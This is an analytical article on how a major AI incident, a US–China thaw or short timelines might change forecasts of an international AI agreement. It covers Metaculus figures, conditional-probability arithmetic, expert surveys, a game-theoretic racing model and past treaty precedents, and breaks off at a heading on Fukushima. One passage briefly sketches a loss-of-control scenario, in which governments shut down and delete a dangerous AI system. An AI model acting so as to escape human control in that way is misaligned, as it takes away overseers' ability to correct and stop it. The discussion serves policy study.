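# Would a Disaster, a US–China Thaw or Short AI Timelines Bring an International AI Agreement Sooner?

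## What is a conditional forecast of an AI agreement, and how can it mislead?

In an international agreement on advanced AI, governments agree to limit, or at least monitor, the development of the most capable AI systems. It need not be a formal treaty. Most people who forecast one have in mind an agreement that includes the United States and China, because those two countries lead the field. No such agreement existed in early December 2026.

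A *baseline forecast* is the probability of an agreement by some date, with no assumption about what happens first. A *conditional forecast* is that probability assuming a particular event has happened, or has not. The most common conditions are a major AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm), a thaw in US–China relations, and short timelines, meaning that transformative AI arrives by about 2030. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Conditional forecasts are attractive because they tie the odds to events that people can watch for, but they are easy to get wrong, and readers can easily misread even a correct one.

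### A hotline, a statement and a cap on training

Headlines use "AI agreement" for outcomes that have little in common. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue for November after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. This hotline and dialogue commit both sides to talk but don't limit what either can build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, accordingly wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had warned beforehand not to expect a treaty from the talks.

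A political statement goes a little further. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results of the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, as modest. The biggest advance it lists is the joint position Presidents Biden and Xi took in November 2024 against giving AI control of nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both statements are about how armed forces use AI, and neither limits or monitors what a company or ministry may train. At the November 2026 talks, Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump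 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) recounts.

Binding limits with verification, meaning checks that each party is keeping its word, would look very different. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research. The parties would have to verify compliance because they do not trust each other.

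The hotline has already been announced, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues describe is far from being signed. The choice of outcome can therefore change a forecast more than any condition does, and a reader who hears that experts expect "cooperation on AI" should check whether they meant a hotline or a cap on training runs.

### The baseline: about one in six to one in four by 2030

The nearest thing to a standing baseline is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), a question that opened in March of that year. Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers submit probabilities and are scored once the outcome is known. To count, the treaty has to control or monitor AI development. This is a looser requirement than binding limits, since a treaty that only monitored development would count. It is also stricter than "agreement" in the broad sense,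 because an informal accord presumably wouldn't qualify.

A related question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about the signing of a treaty rather than membership. Both questions appear in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection that shows how many people answered each. Metaculus' membership forecast for 2030 was 20% in October 2024 and has fallen slightly since, while the forecast for 2040 had risen slightly to 42% by August 2025.

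| Outcome | Reading | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries party to a treaty | Metaculus, October 2024 | 22 or fewer | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both countries party to a treaty | Metaculus, July 2025 | 22 or fewer | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries party to a treaty | Metaculus, August 2025 | 22 or fewer | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Both countries party to a treaty | Metaculus, August–October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
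| Both countries have signed a treaty | Metaculus, January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both countries have signed a treaty | Metaculus, August–October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

Signature should be more likely than membership, because states sign treaties before they ratify them and sometimes never ratify. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. But ratification probably doesn't explain all of the early gap between the 59% forecast for signature by 2035 and the forecast of about 30% for membership, because each came from a small group, and the two groups were probably different people. Between January and autumn 2025, the signature question gained seven forecasters and its 2040 figure fell by 21 points, which is more than nine months of new information about 2040 could explain.

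Related questions have drawn many more forecasters. By July 2026, 820 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers only 2026. Another 86 gave a 35% chance in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, which requires at least three G7 members to take part. China is not in the G7, so the organization could form without it. Mistaking the 35% for the chance of a US–China agreement would roughly double the baseline.

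All the treaty forecasts were made before the incidents and summits of 2026. Two dozen volunteers' forecasts can't support an estimate much more precise than a one-in-six to one-in-four chance of a treaty by 2030.

### What the arithmetic allows

Write A for an agreement by a given date and D for a disaster by the same date. The conditional probability of A given D is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of D:

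P(A|D) = P(A and D) / P(D)

In words: of all the futures that contain a disaster, this is the share that also contain an agreement. The baseline is then a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts:

P(A) = P(D) · P(A|D) + P(not D) · P(A|not D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster before 2035 has a 30% chance, and that an agreement has a 45% chance if the disaster happens and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The baseline, meaning the overall chance of an agreement, is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.135 + 0.105 = 0.24, or 24%.

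The baseline of 24% already accounts for the possibility of a disaster. If the disaster happens, this forecaster moves to 45%, a rise of 21 points rather than the 30 that separate the two branches. Each year without a disaster lowers the forecast toward 15%.

The identity also caps P(A|D) at P(A)/P(D), which here is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. If the forecaster already thinks the condition is 90% likely, the cap drops to about 27%, barely above the 24% baseline. Someone who is nearly sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 therefore cannot also hold that its arrival would greatly raise the odds of an agreement by that date, because their baseline already includes its effect.

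A third consequence is that readers of surveys can confuse the probability of a disaster given an agreement with the probability of an agreement given a disaster. In the example, the first is 56%, because 0.135 of the 0.24 probability of an agreement comes through the disaster branch, while the second is below 50%. Surveys often measure something closer to the first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, more than 70% of respondents named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. They weren't estimating how often an accident would lead to change, and "change" is much broader than a US–China agreement.

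### Sooner, or likelier?

A condition can bring an agreement forward without making it much more likely in the end. Another invented forecaster gives an agreement a 10% chance by 2030, 25% by 2035 and 45% by 2040 if nothing dramatic happens, and 30%, 42% and 48% if a serious incident occurs in 2027. The incident triples the chance of an agreement by 2030 but adds only three percentage points by 2040. A conditional forecast that gives only one date can't show that the incident mainly changes the timing.

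Short timelines could raise the chance of an agreement by 2030, because governments might hurry. They could also lower the chance of ever getting a useful agreement, because governments would have fewer years before one came too late to matter.

The date of the condition matters as well as the date of the outcome. "If there is a disaster by 2035" covers both a disaster in 2027, with eight years left to negotiate, and one in late 2034. Diplomacy is slow even when both sides are willing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 summit, expects the US–China safety dialogue to take at least one to two years, and does not expect it to end in a single arms-control treaty.

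### How people produce these numbers

The simplest method is to ask the same question twice, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't. In Metaculus's Conditional Cup, 11 forecasters estimated the chance of a US–China AI treaty with and without a US ban or forced sale of TikTok. Metaculus then annulled the question whose condition was not met. Prediction markets can use the same method, with real or play money. Traders bet on an agreement "if there is a disaster", and the market refunds every bet if there is none. Since the bets count only if a disaster happens, the price should settle near P(A|D).

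Workshops produce more detailed material but fewer clear probabilities. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030 that varied in how fast AI takes off and how far laboratories and countries cooperate. Experts then named and ranked the developments that would push the world toward each one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, uses AI progress as the condition in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the probabilities that AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in past geopolitical tournaments) gave under specific progress scenarios. One of the outcomes was a major government restricting the release of an AI model, which is a policy response, but a national one.

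For other estimates, the forecaster breaks the path to an agreement into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. One common step is a *risk awareness moment*, Oliver Guest's term for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make costly measures possible, though not guaranteed. If an agreement requires such a moment, it can't be more likely than the moment itself, and Guest lowers the estimates to account for this.

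As an illustration with invented numbers, a 50% chance of an incident, a 50% chance that the incident brings a risk awareness moment and a 40% chance that an agreement follows give a 10% chance of an agreement by that route. This underestimates the overall chance of an agreement, because concern might build without any incident, or the two governments might agree for reasons of their own. The estimate will also be wrong if the forecaster uses a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given all the earlier steps, an error that is hard for outsiders to spot.

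### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most careful example of conditional forecasting. It is about human extinction from AI by 2100, but its method would also apply to agreements. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each node is a possible event, and each link gives the factor by which that event raises or lowers the chance of the next.

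Interviewers spoke one-on-one with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then proposed events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability a lot. Question writers turned these rough ideas into 75 forecasting questions with explicit resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters screened all 75 at about a minute per question. They then spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, and 11 experts each answered a random handful.

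For each question, participants gave the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. The survey software checked each pair against the ceiling described above and prompted participants to revise inconsistent numbers. McCaslin and colleagues then ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how far learning the answer would shift a forecaster's belief, weighted by how likely each answer is. An event that would shift that belief a great deal but almost certainly will not happen therefore scores low.

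Two of the 75 questions concern how governments respond, and neither gives the probability of an agreement after a disaster. One resolves positively if, by 2050, AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended and a panel of experts then judges that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. On average, the superforecasters found this the most informative question of all. But it combines the disaster and the poor response into a single event, so without a separate estimate for the disaster, nobody can work out how likely a poor response would be after one. The forecasts also give the probability of extinction given the response, when what is needed here is the probability of a response given a disaster.

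The other question comes closer. An interviewee had imagined a major AI disaster that leads to "very strong coordination" among the United States, China, Israel and others. The question writers turned this into a question about whether, by 2050, there will be an intergovernmental organisation that promotes and verifies standards for AI development, with a budget of at least $20 million. The United States and China must both belong, and a panel of experts must agree that its leaders understand extreme AI risk. These criteria are a good working definition of limits with verification. But the question writers dropped the disaster, leaving a question only about the organisation, and it did not reach the full survey.

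Metaculus has since hosted a version that does isolate the response. In *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), forecasters estimate the chance that the policy response will then be insufficient. The forecast was 75% early on, from 23 forecasters, and 78% by autumn 2025, from 34. This is a conditional forecast about policy after a disaster, but it doesn't measure the chance of an agreement. The US and China might sign a treaty that experts judge too weak, or they might cut the risk through domestic law and sign nothing.

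### Evidence that is not a cause

McCaslin and colleagues say in a footnote that the links in their trees need not be causal, and that the interviewers did not probe for causes. In nearly every conditional forecast, the condition likewise need not cause the outcome, which is easy to forget.

Suppose that AI progress is either fast or slow, with even odds. If it is fast, an incident has a 50% chance and an agreement a 40% chance. If it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Suppose also that incidents have no effect on diplomacy, so at either speed an agreement is equally likely with or without an incident. A perfectly accurate forecaster will still give a 35% chance of an agreement if there is an incident and about 21% if there is none, because an incident is a sign that progress is fast. The 14-point gap is correct as a forecast, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of incidents, which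 is zero in this example.

A thaw raises the same difficulty. Leaders who extend a trade truce may already have been willing to bargain over AI, in which case the truce results from that willingness. The correlation is enough for predicting an agreement, but someone deciding whether to use political capital on a thaw to bring about an agreement needs the causal effect, which a paired question does not measure. The usual remedy is to ask forecasters to hold the likely common causes fixed, for example by giving the odds of an agreement with and without an incident at the same pace of AI progress.

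Conditions also overlap. In an earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with opposed views on AI risk spend eight weeks looking for events that would change their minds. The researchers later noted that they had not asked how correlated those events were, so they could not tell how anyone would update if several happened together. McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events, which took so much work that only seven people did it. Covering an incident, a thaw and short timelines would take eight combinations. A forecaster who raises the odds of an agreement separately for each, as if they were independent, counts some of the same news two or three times.

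### Thresholds, samples and branches that never resolve

"After an AI disaster" can refer to events of very different sizes. The conditional trees set the threshold at a million deaths. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a commenter complained that a market about warning shots (events short of global catastrophe that make extreme future risks from AI seem real) would resolve only if AI killed at least a billion people. The commenter suggested a dramatic accident with a hundred or more deaths instead. The highest of these thresholds is ten million times the lowest. If one forecaster pictures a crippled hospital network and another pictures the death of a whole city, they may give the same probability for different reasons, or give different probabilities even though they agree about everything else.

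A conditional forecast can also mislead when few people contribute to it. In McCaslin and colleagues' main survey, the superforecasters' top-ranked event for 2030 was AI shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or similar. On average, the event multiplied their extinction estimates by 13.4, but this was due to one of the eight respondents, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and a hundredfold update, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven averaged no change, so the mean was (100 + 7)/8. The group's average extinction estimate also rose from 0.25% to 0.94% between summer 2023 and spring 2024, largely because two people changed their minds. McCaslin and colleagues disclose all this and ask readers not to put undue weight on the ratings. The Metaculus treaty questions have more forecasters, but not many more, and those forecasters are self-selected.

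AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise but objects to governments using them to justify restricting people's freedom. Forecasts of an agreement have somewhat better evidence behind them, because states have negotiated treaties over dangerous technologies before, while there is no track record of human extinctions to consult. A conditional forecast loses part of that advantage when its condition is unprecedented.

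Scoring usually discourages careless forecasting, but it mostly fails here. If AI does not kill a million people before 2050, the forecasts of what governments would have done next go unscored, and nobody learns which of the 34 had good judgement. If AI kills a billion, few people expect Manifold to still exist to pay out, as the same commenter observed. If an incident does happen, a platform may be able to score the forecast of what the two governments would do after it, but no one can observe whether they would have reached an agreement without it. The platform therefore can never score a forecast of how much the incident changed the chance of an agreement, which is what people who ask about disasters and treaties most want to know.

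## How much does a major AI incident raise the estimated chance of an agreement?

The closest published estimate comes from a 2023 workshop and concerns American policy rather than a treaty. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 Metaculus professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy for two days. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

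Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in AI training runs by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that a warning shot would persuade politicians to support proposals that seemed too extreme to them at the time.

The threefold increase is in the chance of a limit that the United States could adopt on its own, without an international agreement. The workshop also produced an unconditional forecast of a treaty, giving a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would sign one requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs. That is close to the 19% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave in July 2025 of both countries being party to a treaty by 2030. Nobody at the workshop published a forecast of how a catastrophe would change the chance of a treaty.

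The condition was also very easy to meet. The organisers counted any disaster, or run of disasters within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. They set no minimum for deaths or damage. Participants put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

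An 80% condition leaves little room for an update. The ceiling on conditional forecasts is here 0.16/0.80, or 20%. So by the workshop's own numbers, a moderate catastrophe could lift the odds of a treaty by 2030 from 16% to 20% at the very most, and only if a treaty were impossible without one. (Medians from different handfuls of people needn't fit together this neatly, but the point survives some noise.)

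The United States had not limited training compute by the 2025 deadline, but this is almost no evidence of whether 30% and 10% were good forecasts. A more instructive forecast is the 15% chance participants gave of the United States requiring developers to report large training runs by 2026. Five months later, in October 2023, President Biden's executive order imposed such a requirement without a disaster to prompt it.

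One workshop group also wrote a story of how an incident might lead to a treaty. In 2026 a terrorist cell uses a language model to blackmail politicians in the United States, China and several other countries, mixing real secrets with faked video. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow, and the press coverage pushes governments toward a pause. The incident leads the United States to propose a ban on the largest training runs, but China resists until it learns that its access to AI chips depends on joining. The group had to assume that China was at least five years behind, which has not turned out to be true.

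### What the Council on Foreign Relations asked

A much larger group answered a vaguer question in 2026. Between 30 April and 16 June, the Council on Foreign Relations emailed a survey to its members and those of a foreign-policy institute network that it runs. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered every section, and another 119 covered only the first two, which included the question about accidents.

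Among respondents who gave details about themselves, 73% rated their familiarity with international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% did so for the technical side of AI. About 41% were 65 or older. Most (84%) were based in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, which is a limitation for any estimate that depends on Beijing.

Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used a slider to estimate how coherent international AI governance would be in 2035. Full coherence meant that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. The average answer was 32 out of 100. Respondents then rated how far each of seven events would shift their estimate if it happened within three years. One was a serious AI accident or security incident "with international repercussions".

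More than 70% thought such an accident would make governance more coherent, and 9% expected it to have minimal effect. The rest, up to a fifth, presumably thought it would make governance more fragmented.

The Council's summary article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal), presented this as the finding mentioned earlier, that a serious accident is "the most likely trigger for change". The survey could not have produced that result, because respondents rated each event separately and were never asked which trigger was most likely. They were also told to suppose that the accident had happened, so their answers don't measure how likely an accident is. More than 70% also thought a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, so by the article's logic a treaty could equally be called the most likely trigger.

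The 70% figure means that most of these experts expect an accident to push governments together rather than apart, but it doesn't measure how far. Someone who moved the slider from 32 to 36 would count towards the 70%, as would someone who moved it to 90. A binding multilateral treaty with verification would be a better outcome to ask about. The Council did ask how likely one was by 2035 in a later question, but without supposing an accident first.

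### How an incident could help

The usual account of why disasters change policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described three "streams" that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains the issues that officials and the public think need action. The policy stream contains worked-out proposals, often drafted years before anyone wants them. The politics stream covers the public mood, who holds office and which interest groups are supportive. Major change becomes possible when all three come together, but someone has to be ready to push a proposal through before they separate.

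An incident acts mainly on the problem stream, by making a risk that sounded speculative feel real. It can also shift the politics. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who would normally block them. They think rapid progress on global AI governance may only be possible once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They give no probability for this, and they stress that the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

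The policy stream is stronger than it was in 2023. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is one proposal governments could adopt. Chatham House recommends preparing more of these "off-the-shelf" agreements. It cites a US-led amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, which was fully drafted years before it became politically feasible in 2016.

The politics stream is the weak one. Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for the United States to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. They also write that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A disaster would not obviously remove either obstacle. Out of fear, the United States could pass a domestic law instead of seeking an agreement, and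 China might guard its models more closely.

Kingdon developed the framework to explain policymaking in the US federal government, but an agreement requires the streams to meet in both Washington and Beijing at about the same time, and on compatible proposals. This is the main reason to doubt that the workshop's threefold increase would apply to a treaty.

### The case that fear won't slow the race

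A stronger objection is that governments could take the danger entirely seriously and race anyway. Tan (2026) makes this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model of two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

The first country to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the runner-up gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe, and the resulting disaster costs each country D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs to the leader (L) and the follower (F) are:

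L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels. As long as the runner-up's share is below half, what remains is:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D has disappeared. However terrible the disaster, it has no effect on the point at which the countries start racing to deploy.

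As an example with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, deploying it subtracts 1 from a country's payoff, a disaster subtracts 10 from each country's payoff, and the runner-up gets no share of the benefits. The countries then race whenever AGI is worth more than 2. If it is worth 8, the leader expects 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, a loss. But the follower expects −5, so each country still prefers to go first.

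A country that ignored its rival would wait to deploy until the expected value was positive, which in this example means until AGI is worth 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". Doubling the damage from a disaster to 20 widens the range to between 2 and 22, so countries race at an expected loss in more situations when the disaster is worse.

Tan applies this to warning shots. If both governments learn from an incident only that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, D goes up and the race continues, and it can even speed up. Suppose each government believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. Deploying first now also prevents what it sees as a riskier deployment by its rival, and that benefit grows with D. When D is 10, the racing threshold falls from 2 to 1. When D is 20, it falls to zero, and each government would deploy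 however little the technology was worth.

### What the result depends on

The derivation is sound, but its result depends heavily on several assumptions, most obviously that the winner takes everything. If the runner-up can expect a quarter of the value, the racing threshold in the example rises from 2 to 4. At a share of 37.5% it reaches 8, and a country whose AGI is worth 8 no longer gains by rushing. The suicide region disappears at about 45%. Above that share, each country decides whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, and the size of the disaster matters again.

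A 45% share for the loser is a demanding requirement, and Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the gains. But assuming the loser gets nothing is also extreme. In the Council's survey, 54% of respondents expected dozens of states and other actors to have frontier AI capabilities by 2035, while 46% expected only two or three. Brandt and Segal report that 68% expected AI's productivity gains to concentrate among advanced economies or a small number of private actors. Neither result shows how the United States and China would divide the gains, but second place would probably be worth something in a world with dozens of frontier developers.

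The chance of safety, π, also remains in the formula after D drops out. An incident could easily change π, particularly if it involved a system that its developers had tested and trusted. If both governments cut their estimate of safety from 50% to 10%, the racing threshold in the original example rises from 2 to 10, so at a value of 8 they both hold off. Tan concentrates on D when discussing warning shots and says little about π.

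Tan compares going first with going second, which assumes that somebody will deploy. That assumption matters most for an agreement, because an agreement offers a third possibility, in which neither country deploys and each gets roughly zero. In the example, zero is better than the payoff from going first (−2) or second (−5). A country that broke the agreement and deployed would also expect −2, so it would do worse by cheating. Throughout the suicide region, both countries would therefore gain from an agreement that each trusted the other to keep, and the gain grows with D.

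Tan recognises a version of this point and contrasts the result with a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while the actual race is already under way and each side assumes the other will make progress.

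The disagreement is therefore about trust. A warning shot gives Washington no reason to wait if it is convinced that Beijing will deploy regardless, but makes a deal more valuable if the two can check on each other. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would let the leading country slow down while its rival was far behind, but expects monitoring to become dangerous near the end of the race, when a country that can see it is about to lose might launch an unsafe system in desperation.

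The model is stronger evidence that developers won't restrain themselves voluntarily after an incident than that governments won't reach an agreement. Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, either by requiring developers to deposit money they would forfeit for an uncertified deployment or by sharing the gains. Both measures would need an authority with power over both countries' developers, or something close to a treaty.

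### Which incidents would matter most

The type of incident probably matters as much as the number of casualties, because an incident can either increase trust or destroy it. Chatham House concludes from past crises that agreement is most likely when the cause is undeniable, all the major powers are hurt about equally, and the field already has respected experts and institutions. Agreement is least likely when the crisis has disputed origins and a convenient culprit, as COVID-19 did.

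Loss of control is the type of incident most relevant to limits on AI development, because it is evidence about the technology rather than the people using it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a case as a plausible future rather than a prediction. In this scenario, governments shut down a dangerous AI system and delete every copy, take the incident as a sign that worse ones will follow, and agree to restrict the size of new training runs.

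The effect would depend heavily on whose system failed. If American and Chinese developers use similar methods, a failure in one country should lower confidence in both countries' systems. But if Washington blamed a Chinese failure on Chinese carelessness, fear of a reckless rival would be a reason to hurry, as Tan describes. The AI break-ins of 2026 had an unusually clear cause, though they did far less damage than most people imagine when they talk about a warning shot.

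*Misuse* by terrorists or criminals gives the two governments a common enemy, which should make cooperation easier. But that cooperation may have little to do with AI development. After an AI-assisted biological attack, the natural responses are controls on DNA synthesis, better disease surveillance and restrictions on who can use certain models. AI's role could also be hard to prove, since a pathogen designed with AI help may look the same as one designed without it. Misuse by a state, or by hackers whom one government suspects the other of sheltering, would more likely become another grievance between them.

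*Military accidents* look the least likely to lead to a broad agreement. If an autonomous weapon kills another country's soldiers, only that country is harmed, and it will blame the other. The two governments might still agree on a narrow rule that doesn't limit training runs, such as keeping humans in charge of certain decisions, because both want to avoid an accidental war.

Failures in banking, power or other infrastructure fit Chatham House's criteria best and are also among the most likely. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, forecasters most often expected a major AI harm event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. Unfortunately, the institutions that make these crises easier to manage would also tend to produce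 narrow solutions, such as bank regulators writing rules for AI in banks.

But uneven harm can also give a country a reason to be careful, even without an agreement, if it expects to suffer most from its own accidents. Tan assumes that a disaster harms both countries equally, which makes sense for human extinction but much less for a warning shot. If the disaster in the earlier example did 10 units of harm to the deploying country and 6 to its rival, the racing threshold would rise from 2 to 6.

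### A rough estimate

We found no later forecast of an international AI agreement that was conditional on an AI incident. Metaculus's Conditional Cup put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if TikTok was banned or forced to be sold and 5% if it wasn't, but neither condition involves an AI incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but that forecast wasn't conditional on an incident either.

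The same panel also estimated the chance of a major incident. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. For the experts, this implies a probability of roughly 31% by 2035.

The Metaculus baseline in autumn 2025 was a 25% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2035. If we take both numbers at face value, we only have to choose how many times more likely a treaty is with an incident than without one.

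| Treaty likelihood with an incident, relative to without | Chance by 2035 without an incident | Chance by 2035 with an incident | Change from the 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 27% | 20% | −5 points |
| 1.5 times | 22% | 32% | +7 points |
| 2 times | 19% | 38% | +13 points |
| 3 times | 15% | 46% | +21 points |

The bottom row uses the workshop's threefold increase, which is probably too high because it came from a handful of people forecasting what one government would do, while a treaty needs the agreement of two. The top row applies if the typical incident leaves Washington and Beijing blaming each other. A multiplier between 1.5 and 2 seems more reasonable, given that most of the Council's experts expected an accident to bring governments closer together. On that assumption, an incident would raise the chance of a treaty by 2035 from 25% to between 32% and 38%.

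## How often have past disasters led to treaties, and how quickly?

Past disasters offer a rough check on that estimate. To see whether warning shots lead to international agreements, The Option Space, a newsletter about AI geopolitics, reviewed cases that people in AI governance often cite. The table lists those cases along with some later and weaker follow-ups. Each delay runs from the event to the day governments signed or adopted the text.

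| Event | What followed | Delay | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | Communication |
| | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | A limit: no nuclear tests except underground |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No treaty | – | – |
| Ozone hole, reported May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | A limit on ozone-depleting chemicals |
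| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Notice and help |
| | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years | General safety duties and peer review |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005 | 2 years | Mainly notice |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | IAEA Action Plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Nothing binding |
| | Vienna Declaration, February 2015 | 4 years | Nothing binding |
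| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | No treaty | – | – |
| COVID-19, early 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 (not yet open for signature) | 5 years | Mainly preparation and sharing |

Four of the eight events led to a binding agreement within two and a half years. The Option Space doesn't count the revised health regulations as a new treaty, but they bind the members of the World Health Organization. Only the test ban and the Montreal Protocol made anyone stop doing something.

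### Chernobyl's five months had a seven-year head start

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979, around 140,000 people left their homes. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nuclear Compensation Convention Takes Effect* (2015) quotes the US regulator's view that the small releases of radiation had no detectable health effects. The US government tightened its own rules. Other governments asked for the American reports and reviewed their own plants, but they had little reason to seek a treaty because no harm had crossed a border.

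The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for civil nuclear power, spent some of the following years preparing for a worse accident. In 1984 and 1985 it published two sets of voluntary guidelines on how states should report accidents and help each other (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*).

The Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two conventions to be drafted. Experts from 62 countries had produced the drafts by mid-August, after five weeks, and the agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents took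 effect a month later.

Governments could move this fast partly because they already had a text to work from. The notification convention was based on earlier voluntary reporting guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Governments took five months to turn those guidelines into a binding treaty. The whole process took seven and a half years, counting from the Three Mile Island accident.

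They also kept the obligations light. A country must report an accident only if contamination is likely to cross a border and could matter for another country's safety, and it can insist that other governments keep the details confidential. The conference set aside proposals to lower the reporting threshold and to cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

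Blix also said that the agency would consider mandatory minimum safety standards. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994. It requires members to maintain a safety regulator and submit reports for the others to criticise. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, describes the convention as "incentive-based". The IAEA's detailed technical standards stayed voluntary.

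### After Fukushima, Washington and Beijing both refused

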